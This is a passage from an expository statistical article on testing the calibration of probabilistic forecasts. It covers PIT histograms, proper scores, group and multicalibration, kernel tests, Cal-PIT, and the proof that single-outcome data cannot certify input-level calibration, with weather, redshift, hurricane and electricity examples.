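For yes-or-no outcomes such as rain, Gneiting and Ranjan proved that probabilistic calibration and auto-calibration are the same condition. The randomised PIT shows why. If rain is treated as the lower outcome, the PIT value on a day with an 80% forecast is a random number between 0 and 0.8 if it rains and between 0.8 and 1 if it doesn't. In Tampere, it rained on only 67% of these days, so their histogram is too low up to 0.8 and too high beyond it, with a step at 0.8. Forecasts with any other probability have their step somewhere else, so they cannot cancel this one.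 If the PIT values are exactly uniform, the frequency of rain must therefore match the forecast at every stated probability. In practice, a histogram with ten bins blurs the steps, and sorting the days by forecast is a more direct check.

With three possible outcomes, each forecast divides the PIT range at two boundaries, and different forecasts can share a boundary. In Gneiting and Ranjan's counterexample, the model issues each of two forecasts half the time.

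| Forecast | Predicted chance of outcomes 0, 1, 2 | Actual frequency of outcomes 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50%, 50%, 0% | 75%, 25%, 0% |
| Second | 50%, 25%, 25% | 25%, 37.5%, 37.5% |

The first forecast's histogram is 1.5 times the correct height below 0.5 and half the correct height above it. The second forecast's histogram has these heights reversed, so the pooled histogram is flat.

Continuous outcomes add another obstacle, because a temperature model, for example, may never issue exactly the same distribution twice. Each distribution then has only one outcome, so there is no frequency to compare with it. Resin and colleagues call auto-calibration "very difficult, if not impossible, to check" for numerical outcomes in general. Statisticians have proposed several tests of it, according to *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024), but they usually check weaker conditions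 that auto-calibration implies.

Threshold calibration is one of these conditions. The tester picks a temperature, say 20 °C, collects the days on which the forecast gave a 30% chance of 20 °C or less, and checks whether 30% of them were that cool. The tester can repeat this for other probabilities and temperatures. A model can pass at every threshold without being auto-calibrated, as the storm forecasts A, B and C do. For example, B and C both give a 25% chance of no storms, and the actual frequencies of 10% and 40% average to 25%.

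### Sharpness

Since the constant forecaster is auto-calibrated, an auditor needs another way to tell it from the ideal forecaster. Its forecasts are vaguer, with 90% intervals 4.65 degrees wide, compared with 3.29 for the ideal forecaster. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, and it depends on the forecasts alone. Gneiting and colleagues propose choosing the sharpest of the calibrated forecasters.

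This rule can go wrong if "calibrated" only means that the PIT histogram is flat. Suppose temperatures are always centred at the seasonal average, with a standard deviation of 1 on half the days and 0.25 on the rest. A forecaster predicts an equal mixture of normal distributions with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 on the volatile days, and of 0.5 and 0.25 on the calm days. The forecasts are too narrow on volatile days and too wide on calm ones, but the errors cancel exactly, so the PIT values are uniform. The forecasts have an average variance of 0.39, compared with 0.53 for the true distributions, so this forecaster would rank above the ideal one under the rule.

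Auto-calibration rules this out. Among inputs that share a forecast, the variance of the outcomes is the average of the inputs' true variances plus the variance of their true means. An auto-calibrated forecaster therefore can't have a lower average variance than the ideal one. However, auditors of numerical forecasts can rarely check for auto-calibration.

### Proper scores

A scoring rule removes the need to check calibration first, because it assigns each forecast a penalty that depends on both the predictive distribution and the outcome. The rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. The most common example is log loss, −ln f(y), where f(y) is the probability (or, for a continuous outcome, the density) that the forecast gave to the observed outcome y. The continuous ranked probability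 score (CRPS) is based on the squared difference between the predictive CDF and a CDF that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. It is in the same units as the outcome, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the absolute error.

Gneiting and colleagues reported both scores for their simulation.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width (degrees) | Log loss | CRPS (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
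| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Constant | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

Both scores rank the ideal forecaster first and the constant forecaster last, even though the constant forecaster is auto-calibrated and the two just above it are not. Those two score better here because they use m, though with errors, while the constant forecaster does not use it.

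The ideal forecaster's expected log loss is exactly ½ ln(2πe), or about 1.419, and the constant forecaster's is ½ ln(4πe), or about 1.766. With 100 outcomes, the observed difference would typically be about five standard errors from zero. Data with one outcome per input are therefore enough to rank these two forecasters, which PIT values alone cannot do with any number of outcomes.

A ranking does not show how far the better model is from the truth. The expected log loss at an input with true distribution G splits into two parts:

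expected log loss = H(G) + D(G‖F)

H(G) is the entropy of G, the expected loss of a forecaster who predicts G. D(G‖F) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far F is from G and is zero only if they are the same. When an auditor subtracts one model's loss from another's on the same inputs, the entropy cancels, leaving the difference between the two models' divergences. With a single model, the auditor knows only the sum of the entropy and the divergence.

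In the simulation, the constant forecaster's loss of 1.766 consists of an entropy of 1.419 and a divergence of 0.347. In a climate where today's weather had no predictive value and each day's temperature was a draw from N(0, 2), the same forecasts would be exactly right, with an entropy of 1.766 and no divergence. The record of forecasts and outcomes would look the same in both climates. The same doubt applies to the ideal forecaster's loss of 1.419. If the input also included a sea temperature that predicted part of the remaining noise, the true distributions would be narrower than N(m, 1), and a lower loss would be possible.

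For discrete outcomes, the score does give an upper limit on the average divergence, because entropy is never negative. A model with an expected log loss of 0.1 has an average divergence of at most 0.1. The limit is of little use when the loss is large, as it must be when outcomes are hard to predict. For continuous outcomes, entropy can be negative, so the loss does not limit the divergence.

Gneiting and Resin divide the average score differently, into quantities that an auditor can estimate:

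average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast. Miscalibration is how much the score would improve if each stated value were corrected to match what happened when the model issued it. Discrimination is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the constant one. In an example with butterfly population forecasts, a baseline model and a regression model were both well calibrated, but the regression had considerably higher discrimination. The regression therefore extracted more information from its inputs, though this comparison doesn't show how much more a perfect model could have extracted. An auditor needs at least two outcomes for the same input to estimate that gap without further assumptions.

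## Testing calibration within parts of the input space

The simplest way to test calibration within parts of the input space is to split the inputs into groups and draw a PIT histogram for each. If the PIT values are uniform within every group on a stated list, the model has group calibration for that list. The constant forecaster's pooled histogram is flat, but its histogram rises from left to right on days with positive m and falls on days with negative m.

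Qi, Yu and Greiner (2024), in *Toward Conditional Distribution Calibration in Survival Prediction*, study models that predict a distribution for how long each patient will live. A tester observes only one time of death per patient, which is not enough to check an individual's distribution, but can compute the predicted probability of surviving past that time, which is one minus the PIT value. In an illustration with six patients in two groups, two of these probabilities fall in each third of the range, so the pooled values look uniform, but one group has no value in the top third. Six patients are too few for a test, but the same pattern among 600 would clearly show miscalibration within that group.

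Medical data often include patients who were still alive at last contact. If a patient's predicted survival probability at that point was 0.6, the predicted survival probability at death must lie between 0 and 0.6, so the tester spreads that patient's count evenly over this range.

The auditor has to choose the groups before looking at the outcomes, because anyone who searches a dataset for a group that looks miscalibrated will find one, even if the model is perfect.

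### Groups by predicted uncertainty

The groups can also be based on the model's own forecasts. Valentin suggests sorting the cases by predicted standard deviation, splitting them into three, five or ten equal-sized bins, and running a coverage or PIT test in each. This can expose a model that is overconfident when its predicted standard deviation is low and underconfident when it is high, a pattern Valentin considers the worst kind of failure for safety.

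The forecaster in the previous section showed the reverse pattern. It was too confident on volatile days and too cautious on calm ones. Because it predicts a larger spread on volatile days, two bins of predicted spread separate the days perfectly. Its 90% intervals cover 81% of outcomes on volatile days and 99% on calm ones.

### How many outcomes each group needs

Suppose a model's 90% intervals cover only 80% of outcomes in some group, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The normal approximation to the binomial distribution gives the required number of outcomes:

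n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The first term in the numerator sets how far below 90% the observed coverage must fall before the test rejects. The second adds enough margin for the test to reject a model with 80% coverage four times out of five. An exact binomial calculation gives a sample size of 78 outcomes, and the test rejects if 65 or fewer fall inside their intervals.

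With 20 groups, each tested at the 5% level, a perfectly calibrated model would fail at least one test 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction tests each group at 0.25% instead, which raises the critical value from 1.645 to 2.807 and the number of outcomes needed to about 139 per group. When groups share no outcomes, their tests are independent and the chance of any false rejection is 4.9%, so the correction is only slightly stricter than a 5% overall level requires.

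| Number of groups | Outcomes per group, true coverage 80% | Outcomes per group, true coverage 85% | Total for 80%, if groups do not overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 253 | 69 |
| 20 | 139 | 523 | 2,780 |
| 100 | 176 | 664 | 17,600 |
| 1,000 | 227 | 862 | 227,000 |

Even with the correction, testing a thousand groups takes only about 3.3 times as many outcomes per group as testing one. Most of the extra data is needed because the outcomes are split among the groups. By this standard, a year of daily forecasts is enough for three groups but not for four.

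### Overlapping groups and multicalibration

Overlapping groups use data more efficiently because each outcome counts in several of them. Suppose a hospital records ten yes-or-no facts about each patient, such as sex, smoking and diabetes. A group can require "yes" for a given fact, require "no", or ignore it. This makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups, and every patient belongs to 1,024 of them. With a Bonferroni correction for all of them, each group needs a little over 300 outcomes by the approximation above. Many of the broad groups would reach that number in a dataset of 10,000 patients, but the narrowest groups, which fix all ten facts, would average about ten patients each.

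Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues developed this idea for yes-or-no outcomes in the 2018 paper *Multicalibration*. A model is multicalibrated for a class of groups if, in every group, the fraction of yes outcomes among members given the same predicted probability is within a small tolerance of that probability. The class can be very large, such as all groups that a small decision tree can pick out. For numerical forecasts, a similar condition is that the PIT value Z satisfies P(Z ≤ a) = a for every level a within every group in the class.

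The paper also describes how to produce such a model:

1. Search for a group and a predicted value where the average outcome differs from the prediction by more than the tolerance.
2. Shift the predictions for those inputs by the size of the gap.
3. Repeat until no such gap remains.

This process has to end because each correction reduces the mean squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities. A correction that shifts the predictions for a share q of the inputs to close a gap of δ reduces that distance by qδ². The distance is at most 1 at the start and can't become negative, so if every correction involves at least 1% of inputs and a gap of at least 0.1, there can be at most 10,000 corrections. This holds even though nobody observes the true probabilities, but the auditor still needs enough outcomes to tell real gaps from chance ones.

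Multicalibration gives no guarantee about groups outside the class. The unfocused forecaster passes the calibration test in every group defined by m, and only an auditor who records its coin tosses can find the error. Adding smaller groups does not solve this, because the groups contain too few outcomes to test long before they shrink to single inputs.

### Andrews's conditional Kolmogorov test

An auditor who wants only one verdict on the model can combine many overlapping groups in a single test. *A Conditional Kolmogorov Test* (Andrews, 1997) extends the Kolmogorov test to models whose predictions depend on inputs. For each observed case, with input x and outcome y, the auditor takes all the cases whose inputs are no larger than x in any coordinate, counts how many of their outcomes are at or below y, and compares this count with the number the forecasts predict. The test statistic is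 the largest gap over all observed cases, scaled by the sample size.

The constant forecaster predicts that m and the temperature will both be at or below zero on 25% of days, but the true figure is 37.5%. Over 200 days, that is about 75 days instead of the predicted 50.

To set the rejection threshold, the tester repeatedly simulates new outcomes from the model at the same inputs and records how large the biggest gap gets by chance. This parametric bootstrap assumes that cases are independent. *Bootstrap Conditional Distribution Tests In the Presence of Dynamic Misspecification* (Corradi and Swanson, 2001) justifies a version for time series that resamples blocks of consecutive observations.

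Andrews proved that the test has power against every fixed alternative, meaning that it will reject any particular wrong model given enough data. The proof does not give a single sample size that is large enough for every possible error. The test also becomes weak when there are many input variables. With ten independent variables, only about one case in a thousand is below the median on all of them, so many groups are nearly empty.

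### Kernel tests compare similar forecasts

Auto-calibration is hard to check when no forecast repeats. Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten (2022), in *Calibration tests beyond classification*, address this by comparing cases with similar forecasts. Their test extends one that *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) introduced for models that choose among a finite set of classes.

The test relies on an equivalence. Take each forecast P with its real outcome Y, and also with an artificial outcome drawn from P itself. The model is auto-calibrated exactly when the pairs with real outcomes have the same joint distribution as the pairs with artificial ones. To compare the two, the test uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two objects are. In the simplest version, each pair of cases i and j contributes

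k(Pᵢ, Pⱼ) × (yᵢ − μᵢ)(yⱼ − μⱼ)

where k is large for similar forecasts and μ is the forecast's mean. If the model is calibrated, the errors of different cases are unrelated and these products average to zero. If the forecasts in some region are all centred too low, the errors there are mostly positive, and so are their products. This version detects only errors in the mean. Widmann and colleagues use kernels on the outcomes that can detect any difference between the distributions.

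In one of their examples, a linear regression fitted to 100 points had nearly correct quantile coverage on 50 new points, but the kernel test rejected the hypothesis that it was calibrated, at the 5% level, on the same 50. The method also works for outcomes with several dimensions, for which an ordinary PIT is not available. It can be slow because the most accurate version compares every pair of cases and averages over each predictive distribution. Glaser, Widmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Scalable Score-Based Kernel Calibration Tests*, avoid those averages by using the slope of the log density.

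A kernel test of this kind still cannot reject the constant forecaster, which is auto-calibrated. The test groups cases by forecast and does not use the inputs.

### Cal-PIT, a regression on PIT values

The tests above give a verdict but say little about where the errors are. *Beyond Point Photo-$z$ Estimates* (2026) takes a simple approach to locating and correcting them in forecasts of galaxy redshift, which astronomers use as a measure of distance. It sorts galaxies into six bins by predicted redshift, measures the distribution of PIT values in each, and corrects the forecasts accordingly. Cal-PIT, which Dey, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conditionally Calibrated Predictive Distributions by Probability-Probability Map*, replaces the bins with a regression on the inputs:

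1. Compute the PIT value Z for each case in a held-out dataset, which the developer did not use to train the model.
2. For each case, draw several levels a at random between 0 and 1, and record a 1 if Z ≤ a and a 0 otherwise.
3. Fit a regression that predicts this indicator from the input x and the level a. Dey and colleagues mostly use a neural network whose output can't fall as a rises.

The fitted function r(a; x) estimates P(Z ≤ a) for inputs like x. If the forecast is right, r(a; x) = a at every level, and a plot of r against a is a diagonal line. If r(0.5; x) is instead 0.69, outcomes near x fall below the predicted median 69% of the time, so the forecast there is centred too high. The difference r(0.95; x) − r(0.05; x) estimates the local coverage of the 90% interval. Drawing many levels for each case helps the regression learn the whole curve, but it adds no new outcomes.

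The same function can correct the forecast. An outcome is at or below y exactly when its PIT value is at or below F(y | x), so if r is exact,

P(Y ≤ y | x) = r(F(y | x); x)

The right-hand side is the corrected forecast. For the constant forecaster, for example, the exact curve is r(a; m) = Φ(√2 Φ⁻¹(a) − m). Its forecast is F(y) = Φ(y/√2), and substituting this for a gives Φ(y − m), the ideal forecast N(m, 1). Given enough data, Cal-PIT would thus recover everything the forecaster had ignored. It would not improve the unfocused forecaster's forecasts unless the regression's inputs included the coin toss.

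A fitted curve always departs from the diagonal a little by chance. To judge whether the departure at x is more than chance, the tester averages the squared gap between r(a; x) and a over many levels. The tester then replaces all the PIT values with random uniform numbers, refits the regression, and repeats this many times to see how large the average gets for a correct model. Dey and colleagues prove that the resulting p-value is valid if the forecasts are right throughout a small ball around x and the regression uses only cases inside it. A rejection is therefore evidence of an error somewhere in the ball, not necessarily at x.

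#### Experiments with Cal-PIT

Dey and colleagues first used simulated data, so they could draw 1,000 outcomes at each test input and measure the true coverage there. They compared Cal-PIT with conformal prediction methods, which guarantee coverage on average over all inputs but not at each one. With 2,000 or more data points, split evenly between training the initial model and calibration, only Cal-PIT consistently reached the intended 90% coverage across the input space. In another simulation, the initial model predicted a normal distribution, but the real distribution was skewed, and the skew varied with the input. With 10,000 calibration points, Cal-PIT reached approximately correct coverage at all inputs, but the conformal methods did not.

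In their main application, Dey and colleagues recalibrated trainZ, a model that gives every galaxy the same distribution of redshifts. It is a real-life constant forecaster, yet it had done well on many of the usual pooled metrics. They recalibrated it with about 44,000 galaxies and measured the result with a loss based on the squared difference between predicted and true densities, where lower is better. The loss fell from about −0.8 to −10.71. The best of the twelve methods in an earlier benchmark scored −10.60, although its developers had designed it to minimise this loss.

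Since trainZ contains no information about individual galaxies, the regression supplied all of it. The result is therefore better evidence that Cal-PIT can build a good forecast than that it can certify one. The loss is also an average over galaxies. For a more local check, Dey and colleagues compared the corrected forecasts for five galaxies with the known redshifts of other galaxies of similar colours and brightness. In each case, the distribution of known redshifts had the same number of peaks as the forecast, either one or two. But this check also assumes that similar galaxies have similar distributions.

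### Diagnostic transport maps for tail events

Local curves can be noisy, as *Re-calibrating Photometric Redshift Probability Distributions Using Feature-space Regression* (2021) noted for an early version of the method. The noise is worst in the tails. If 5% of 2,400 cases are close to the input of interest, only about one of those 120 outcomes would be expected in the lowest 1% of the forecast.

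Cucuzzella, Izbicki and Lee (2026), in *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps*, reduce the noise by restricting the shape of the curve, which they call a diagnostic transport map. At each input it must have the form

G(a) = 1 − (1 − aᵇ)ᶜ

where b and c are positive numbers that a regression predicts from x. If both equal 1, the curve is the diagonal. The regression has to learn only two numbers per input, and outcomes from the middle of the distribution help to determine the tails. If the true curve has a different shape, however, some error will remain however much data there is.

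The authors tested the method on the US National Hurricane Center's 24-hour forecasts of storm intensity. The original model was a normal distribution with the same standard deviation for every storm. They fitted the correction to 2,395 sequences of observations from 171 Atlantic storms between 2000 and 2015, and tested it on 1,274 sequences from 95 storms between 2016 and 2022.

| Measure (lower is better) | Original | Corrected |
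|---|---|---|
| Error of the mean forecast (knots) | 12.11 | 12.05 |
| CRPS, all storms | 6.72 | 6.65 |
| Upper-tail CRPS, all storms | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Upper-tail CRPS, Category 3–5 hurricanes | 0.52 | 0.43 |

The overall improvement was about 1% or less, but the score for the upper tail improved by about 17% for the strongest hurricanes. With Cal-PIT's unrestricted curve, the error of the mean forecast rose to 12.96 knots, so restricting the shape mattered with this amount of data. The tail result is based on few independent cases, because the strongest hurricanes in the test period came from only 21 storms.

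### Selecting cases by their outcomes

An auditor who tests only the days on which an extreme event occurred will make even a perfect forecaster look bad. For example, the ideal forecaster predicts N(m, 1). Among days that turned out more than 2 degrees above the seasonal average, 96% of outcomes are above the predicted median, and about half are above the 90% quantile. Every forecast was right, but the selection favours days on which the unpredictable part of the temperature happened to be high. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because a forecaster can do well in such a test by predicting disasters all the time.

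Groups defined by inputs or forecasts don't have this problem, since both are known before the outcome. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, show how to select by outcome without penalising a correct forecast. For outcomes in a range from a to b, they compute a conditional PIT value:

(F(Y) − F(a)) / (F(b) − F(a))

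The conditional PIT value is the outcome's position within the part of the forecast that lies in the range. If the forecast is right, an outcome known to be in the range is a random draw from that part, so its conditional PIT value is uniform. Suppose m is 1, the range is everything above 2 degrees, and the temperature is 2.5 degrees. The ordinary PIT value is 0.933, which looks extreme, but the conditional PIT value is (0.933 − 0.841) / (1 − 0.841), or about 0.58.

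Conditional PIT values do not depend on how often outcomes fall in the range. Wessel and Allen therefore add a second condition, that the average predicted probability of the range equals the fraction of outcomes in it. A model calibrated overall can fail either condition. To correct such a model, they adjust the forecast separately within each range and then rescale the probabilities of the ranges.

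They applied this to a neural network that forecasts hourly electricity prices in Germany, where prices were negative in 1.9% of hours between 2015 and 2020. Over all hours in 2019 and 2020, the network's PIT values were almost exactly uniform. Among negative prices, the conditional PIT values' distance from uniformity was 0.061 by one measure, because the network predicted prices further below zero than they usually went. Ordinary recalibration barely changed this distance (0.064), and a method that aims for auto-calibration raised it to 0.129. The new method reduced it to 0.005, but its CRPS was slightly worse (2.70 instead of 2.65 euros per megawatt-hour).

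Wessel and Allen's conditions are still averages over inputs. The constant forecaster meets both for every range of temperatures, so the conditions complement group tests but can't replace them.

### What counts as a nearby input

Cal-PIT and diagnostic transport maps estimate a forecast's error at one input from the outcomes observed at other inputs. This works only if the error changes gradually between neighbouring inputs. Even then, the amount of data required rises steeply with the number of input variables. Under a standard smoothness assumption, halving the estimation error takes 16 times as much data with two variables and about 65,000 times as much with 14, unless the inputs effectively vary in fewer directions. Cucuzzella and colleagues also warn that a correction can make a forecast worse if the calibration data lack an important predictor.

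Distance between inputs has a natural meaning when they are measurements of weather or galaxies, but the auditor has to choose a definition of distance for prompts to a language model. Two prompts could count as near if they involve the same kind of task, share a template, or have embeddings (the lists of numbers a model computes to represent a text) that are close together. They could also count as near if the model's forecasts for them are similar, as in the kernel tests.

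Any of these choices gives a valid group or kernel test as long as the auditor makes it before seeing the outcomes, because a model whose forecasts are all correct is calibrated in every group. A bad choice reduces the test's power, so the main risk is passing a model that is wrong. For example, "Is 91 prime?" and "Is 97 prime?" are close by almost any measure. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 80% for both, that is too high for 91, which is 7 × 13, and too low for 97, which is prime. A regression that treats the two prompts as neighbours would estimate the rate of "yes" at 50%, which makes 80% look too high for both. If the neighbourhood also contained three other numbers, all prime and all given 80% by the model, the estimated rate would be four in five and the regression would detect no error.

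## Why one outcome per input cannot certify every predicted distribution

If the auditor assumes nothing about how a model's errors at different inputs are related, no test using one outcome per input can establish input-level calibration, however many inputs it covers.

### Fair coins and fixed coins

Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance of heads for each of 10,000 different coins, and an auditor can toss each coin once. If every coin is fair, every prediction is exactly right. But suppose that before making each coin, the mint tossed a fair coin to decide whether to stamp heads on both sides or tails on both sides. Then every prediction is wrong, because each coin's true probability of heads is either 0 or 1.

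The auditor's data have the same distribution whether the coins are fair or fixed. They are 10,000 independent results, each equally likely to be heads or tails. A test that accepts the model 95% of the time when the coins are fair will therefore also accept it 95% of the time when they are fixed. Tossing each coin again would soon distinguish the two cases, but the data include only one toss per coin.

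### The general result

Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, prove a general version for numerical outcomes. They measure a model's error at an input x by how far its PIT values there are from uniform:

err(x) = ∫₀¹ |P(Fₓ(Y) ≤ u | x) − u| du

Here Fₓ is the predictive CDF at x, and Y is a draw from the true conditional distribution. The integral is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the distribution of the PIT values and the uniform distribution, which is the area between their CDFs. It is zero if the forecast is right and can't exceed 1/2.

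Let a world W be a joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, and let T be any test that examines n cases from W and answers yes or no to the model. Proposition 1 of the paper concerns worlds in which no single input has positive probability, as when inputs are exact measurements. If

P(T = yes in W) = κ > 0,

then there is another world W′, with the same distribution of inputs, in which

P(T = yes in W′) ≥ κ, and err(x) ≥ 1/4 at every input x.

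The model must be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same forecast for the same input. T can be any method, including a PIT test, a regression or one not yet invented.

The proof follows the coin example:

1. For every input x, draw one outcome g(x) from the true distribution at x in W. In the fixed world W_g, inputs arrive as before, but the outcome at x is always g(x).
2. The n inputs in the auditor's data are all different, because no input has positive probability. The auditor therefore sees n separate draws, each from the true distribution at its own input. Averaged over the random choice of g, the data have exactly the same distribution as in W.
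3. The probability of a yes, averaged over g, is therefore κ. At least one g must do as well as the average, and its world is W′.

It remains to show that the model is badly wrong in W′. The outcome at x never varies there, so the PIT value at x is always the same number c. Its CDF is 0 below c and 1 from c upwards, which gives

err(x) = ∫₀ᶜ u du + ∫꜀¹ (1 − u) du = c²/2 + (1 − c)²/2 = 1/4 + (c − 1/2)²

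This is at least 1/4, half the largest possible error, and equals 1/4 only when the outcome is always the predicted median.

The proof overlooks that, with infinitely many inputs and an independent draw at each, g is generally non-measurable, meaning too irregular to define a probability distribution. One way to fix this is to divide the input space into M cells of equal probability and draw one random quantile level for each cell. The outcome at x is then the quantile of the true distribution at x, taken at the level drawn for x's cell. If the n inputs fall in different cells, the data have the same distribution as in W, and the probability that any two share a cell is at most n(n − 1)/(2M). With M large enough, we can find a fixed world that passes the test with a probability as close to κ as we like.

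### Prompts rarely repeat

Prompts to a language model are strings of text, so each one can have a positive probability and be drawn more than once. The argument still works if repeats are rare. Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 prompts from a billion equally likely ones. There are about 50 million pairs of draws, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of matching, so the expected number of repeated pairs is about 0.05. A test that accepts a correct model 95% of the time therefore accepts it at least 90% of the time, on average, in worlds where every prompt has a fixed outcome.

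Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2017) had already proved a result of this kind for yes-or-no outcomes in *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting*. They showed that no test can accept with probability above 2/3 when every predicted probability is right and also with probability below 1/3 when the average error is large, if every input's probability of being drawn is below 1/(10n²), where n is the number of observed outcomes. For 10,000 outcomes, that threshold is one in a billion. For a model that always predicts 50%, an average error above 0.25 counts as large, and the error for fixed coins is 0.5.

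In a simulation, Gao and colleagues generated artificial documents so they could compute the true probability that each was about a given topic. A standard classifier was almost perfectly calibrated when they grouped documents by predicted probability, yet its average error on individual documents was very large.

### An objection to deterministic worlds

Liu, Cai and Li (2023), in *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods*, call the measure of error in Proposition 1 "a little suspicious". When the outcome at x is certain, even a forecaster who knows that outcome has a constant PIT value, and therefore an error of at least 1/4. They conclude that the result does not rule out input-level calibration when the true distributions are continuous.

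The objection is right about the measure, but the argument doesn't depend on deterministic outcomes. Zhao and colleagues note that true distributions with a small positive variance would also work. For example, we can cut each predictive distribution into 100 slices of equal predicted probability. For each input, we then choose one slice at random according to the slices' true probabilities, and let the outcome vary within it as it does in W. For the forecast centred at 18 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, one slice runs from 19.05 to 19.11 °C.

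The data again have the same distribution as in W, but the true distributions are now continuous. A forecaster who knew them would have uniform PIT values at every input. The model's PIT values at x stay within a range 0.01 wide, so its error is at least 0.99²/4, or about 0.245. The auditor cannot learn from single-draw data how much of the spread in the outcomes remains once the input is known.

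### Refuting a model is still possible

Proposition 1 limits what passing a test can establish. If a test rejects correct models 5% of the time, there is some world in which the model is wrong at every input and the test still rejects it at most 5% of the time. The proposition does not weaken the evidence from a rejection, since a model that is right at every input would rarely be rejected.

Single-draw data can also confirm weaker properties. Gao and colleagues prove that, with enough validation data, an auditor can verify to any desired precision that outcome frequencies match the predicted probabilities within every probability range. Fair and fixed coins both have this property, so the auditor doesn't need to know which kind they have.

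The result is consistent with Andrews's proof that the conditional Kolmogorov test will reject any particular wrong model, given enough data. If the mint had put heads on all the heavy coins and tails on all the light ones, the test would soon reject the 50% forecasts. Detecting a more complicated rule would take more data, and for any given number of coins, some rules are too complicated for the test to detect.

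A better model can also refute the 50% forecasts. If a rival model correctly predicts 600 of 1,000 new tosses, the coins can't all be fair, because if they were, the probability of 600 or more correct guesses would be below one in a billion. Failing to find such a model is much weaker evidence that the coins are fair, since there may be a rule that nobody has found.

### Intervals for individual inputs

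An auditor might want a confidence interval for the true probability at each input instead of a verdict on the model. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studies methods that are valid without assumptions, so that in every world a 90% interval contains the true probability for at least 90% of new inputs. If no input has positive probability, such an interval must also contain the next outcome, coded as 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. This is again because the data could have come from a fixed world, where the true probability equals the outcome.

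For fair coins, Barber's lower bound on the average length of a 90% interval is 0.9, whatever the sample size. An auditor could match this bound without any data by reporting the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and an empty interval otherwise. If every coin had a 90% chance of heads, the bound would be 0.5. The intervals stay wide even though every coin has the same true probability, because the method must also work when the probabilities differ.

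Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved a related result about prediction intervals, which aim to contain the outcome rather than its probability. When no single input has positive probability, a method that guarantees 90% coverage at almost every input, not just on average across inputs, whatever distribution generates the data, must produce intervals of infinite expected length.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) give a short proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. They change the world slightly, so that with a probability of one in a billion the input is one particular x and the temperature is 1,000 °C. A dataset of 10,000 cases has only about a one in 100,000 chance of containing this event, so the method will almost always produce the same interval at x as before. But in the changed world the outcome at x is always 1,000 °C, so the interval must include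 1,000 °C at least 90% of the time. The same argument applies to any other temperature.

Relaxing the guarantee helps only a little. Suppose the intervals must cover 90% of outcomes within every group that contains at least 5% of inputs. Using 99.5% intervals everywhere is a simple way to achieve this, because even if one group contained all the misses, they would be 0.5% of all inputs and therefore at most 10% of that group. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the average width must be at least about 5.6 degrees, compared with 3.3 for an ordinary 90% interval.

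Zhao and colleagues show that single-draw data cannot certify calibration within every large group, even if "large" means almost half of all inputs. Among the fixed coins, for instance, the double-headed ones make up about half, and the 50% forecast is wrong for all of them. Group tests avoid this problem because the auditor lists the groups in advance, and nobody could have listed the double-headed coins before tossing them.

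### Assuming smoothness

If similar inputs have similar true distributions, the auditor can treat neighbouring inputs almost as repeats. Suppose we can sort the coins by weight, and know that the probability of heads differs by at most 0.02 among any 1,000 neighbouring coins. The share of heads among those 1,000 then estimates each coin's probability to within about 0.05, allowing 0.03 for random variation and 0.02 for differences between the coins. If the coins are fixed, this assumption holds only when all 1,000 are of the same kind, because the probabilities for a double-headed and a double-tailed coin differ by 1.

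Liu and colleagues prove a result of this kind for the quantiles of numerical outcomes. Their method collects the cases within a chosen distance of x and takes the quantile of their outcomes. They assume that the true quantile changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and add some milder conditions. With d input variables and n cases, the mean squared error is then at most of order

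L^(2d/(d+2)) × n^(−2/(d+2))

up to logarithmic factors, and they show that no other method can improve on this rate. The power of n is the reason so many input variables require so much data, as with the regressions in the previous section. The power of L suggests a partial remedy, which is to apply the method to the errors of a good point forecast, since these usually change less from one input to the next than the outcomes do. With two input variables, halving L halves the bound on the mean squared error.

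Liu and colleagues present their result as compatible with the impossibility results. They consider the guarantee studied by Lei and Wasserman too strict for practice, because it must hold at almost every input with a finite sample. Their own guarantee applies to the average squared error, or to the limit as the sample size goes to infinity.

Their result helps a developer who wants to estimate the true distributions, but an auditor would also have to know that L is small. This matters because, as the paper also proves, any estimator can converge arbitrarily slowly without a smoothness assumption. The proof uses worlds where every input has a fixed outcome of −1 or +1.

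The missing assumption cannot come from the data either. Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate this by drawing two curves for the same points. The points scatter noisily around the smooth curve, while the jagged curve runs almost exactly through them. No test can determine which curve is true without further assumptions. Physical knowledge may justify assuming smoothness for temperature forecasts, but that assumption is harder to defend for questions such as whether 91 or 97 is prime.

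### Restricting the tests

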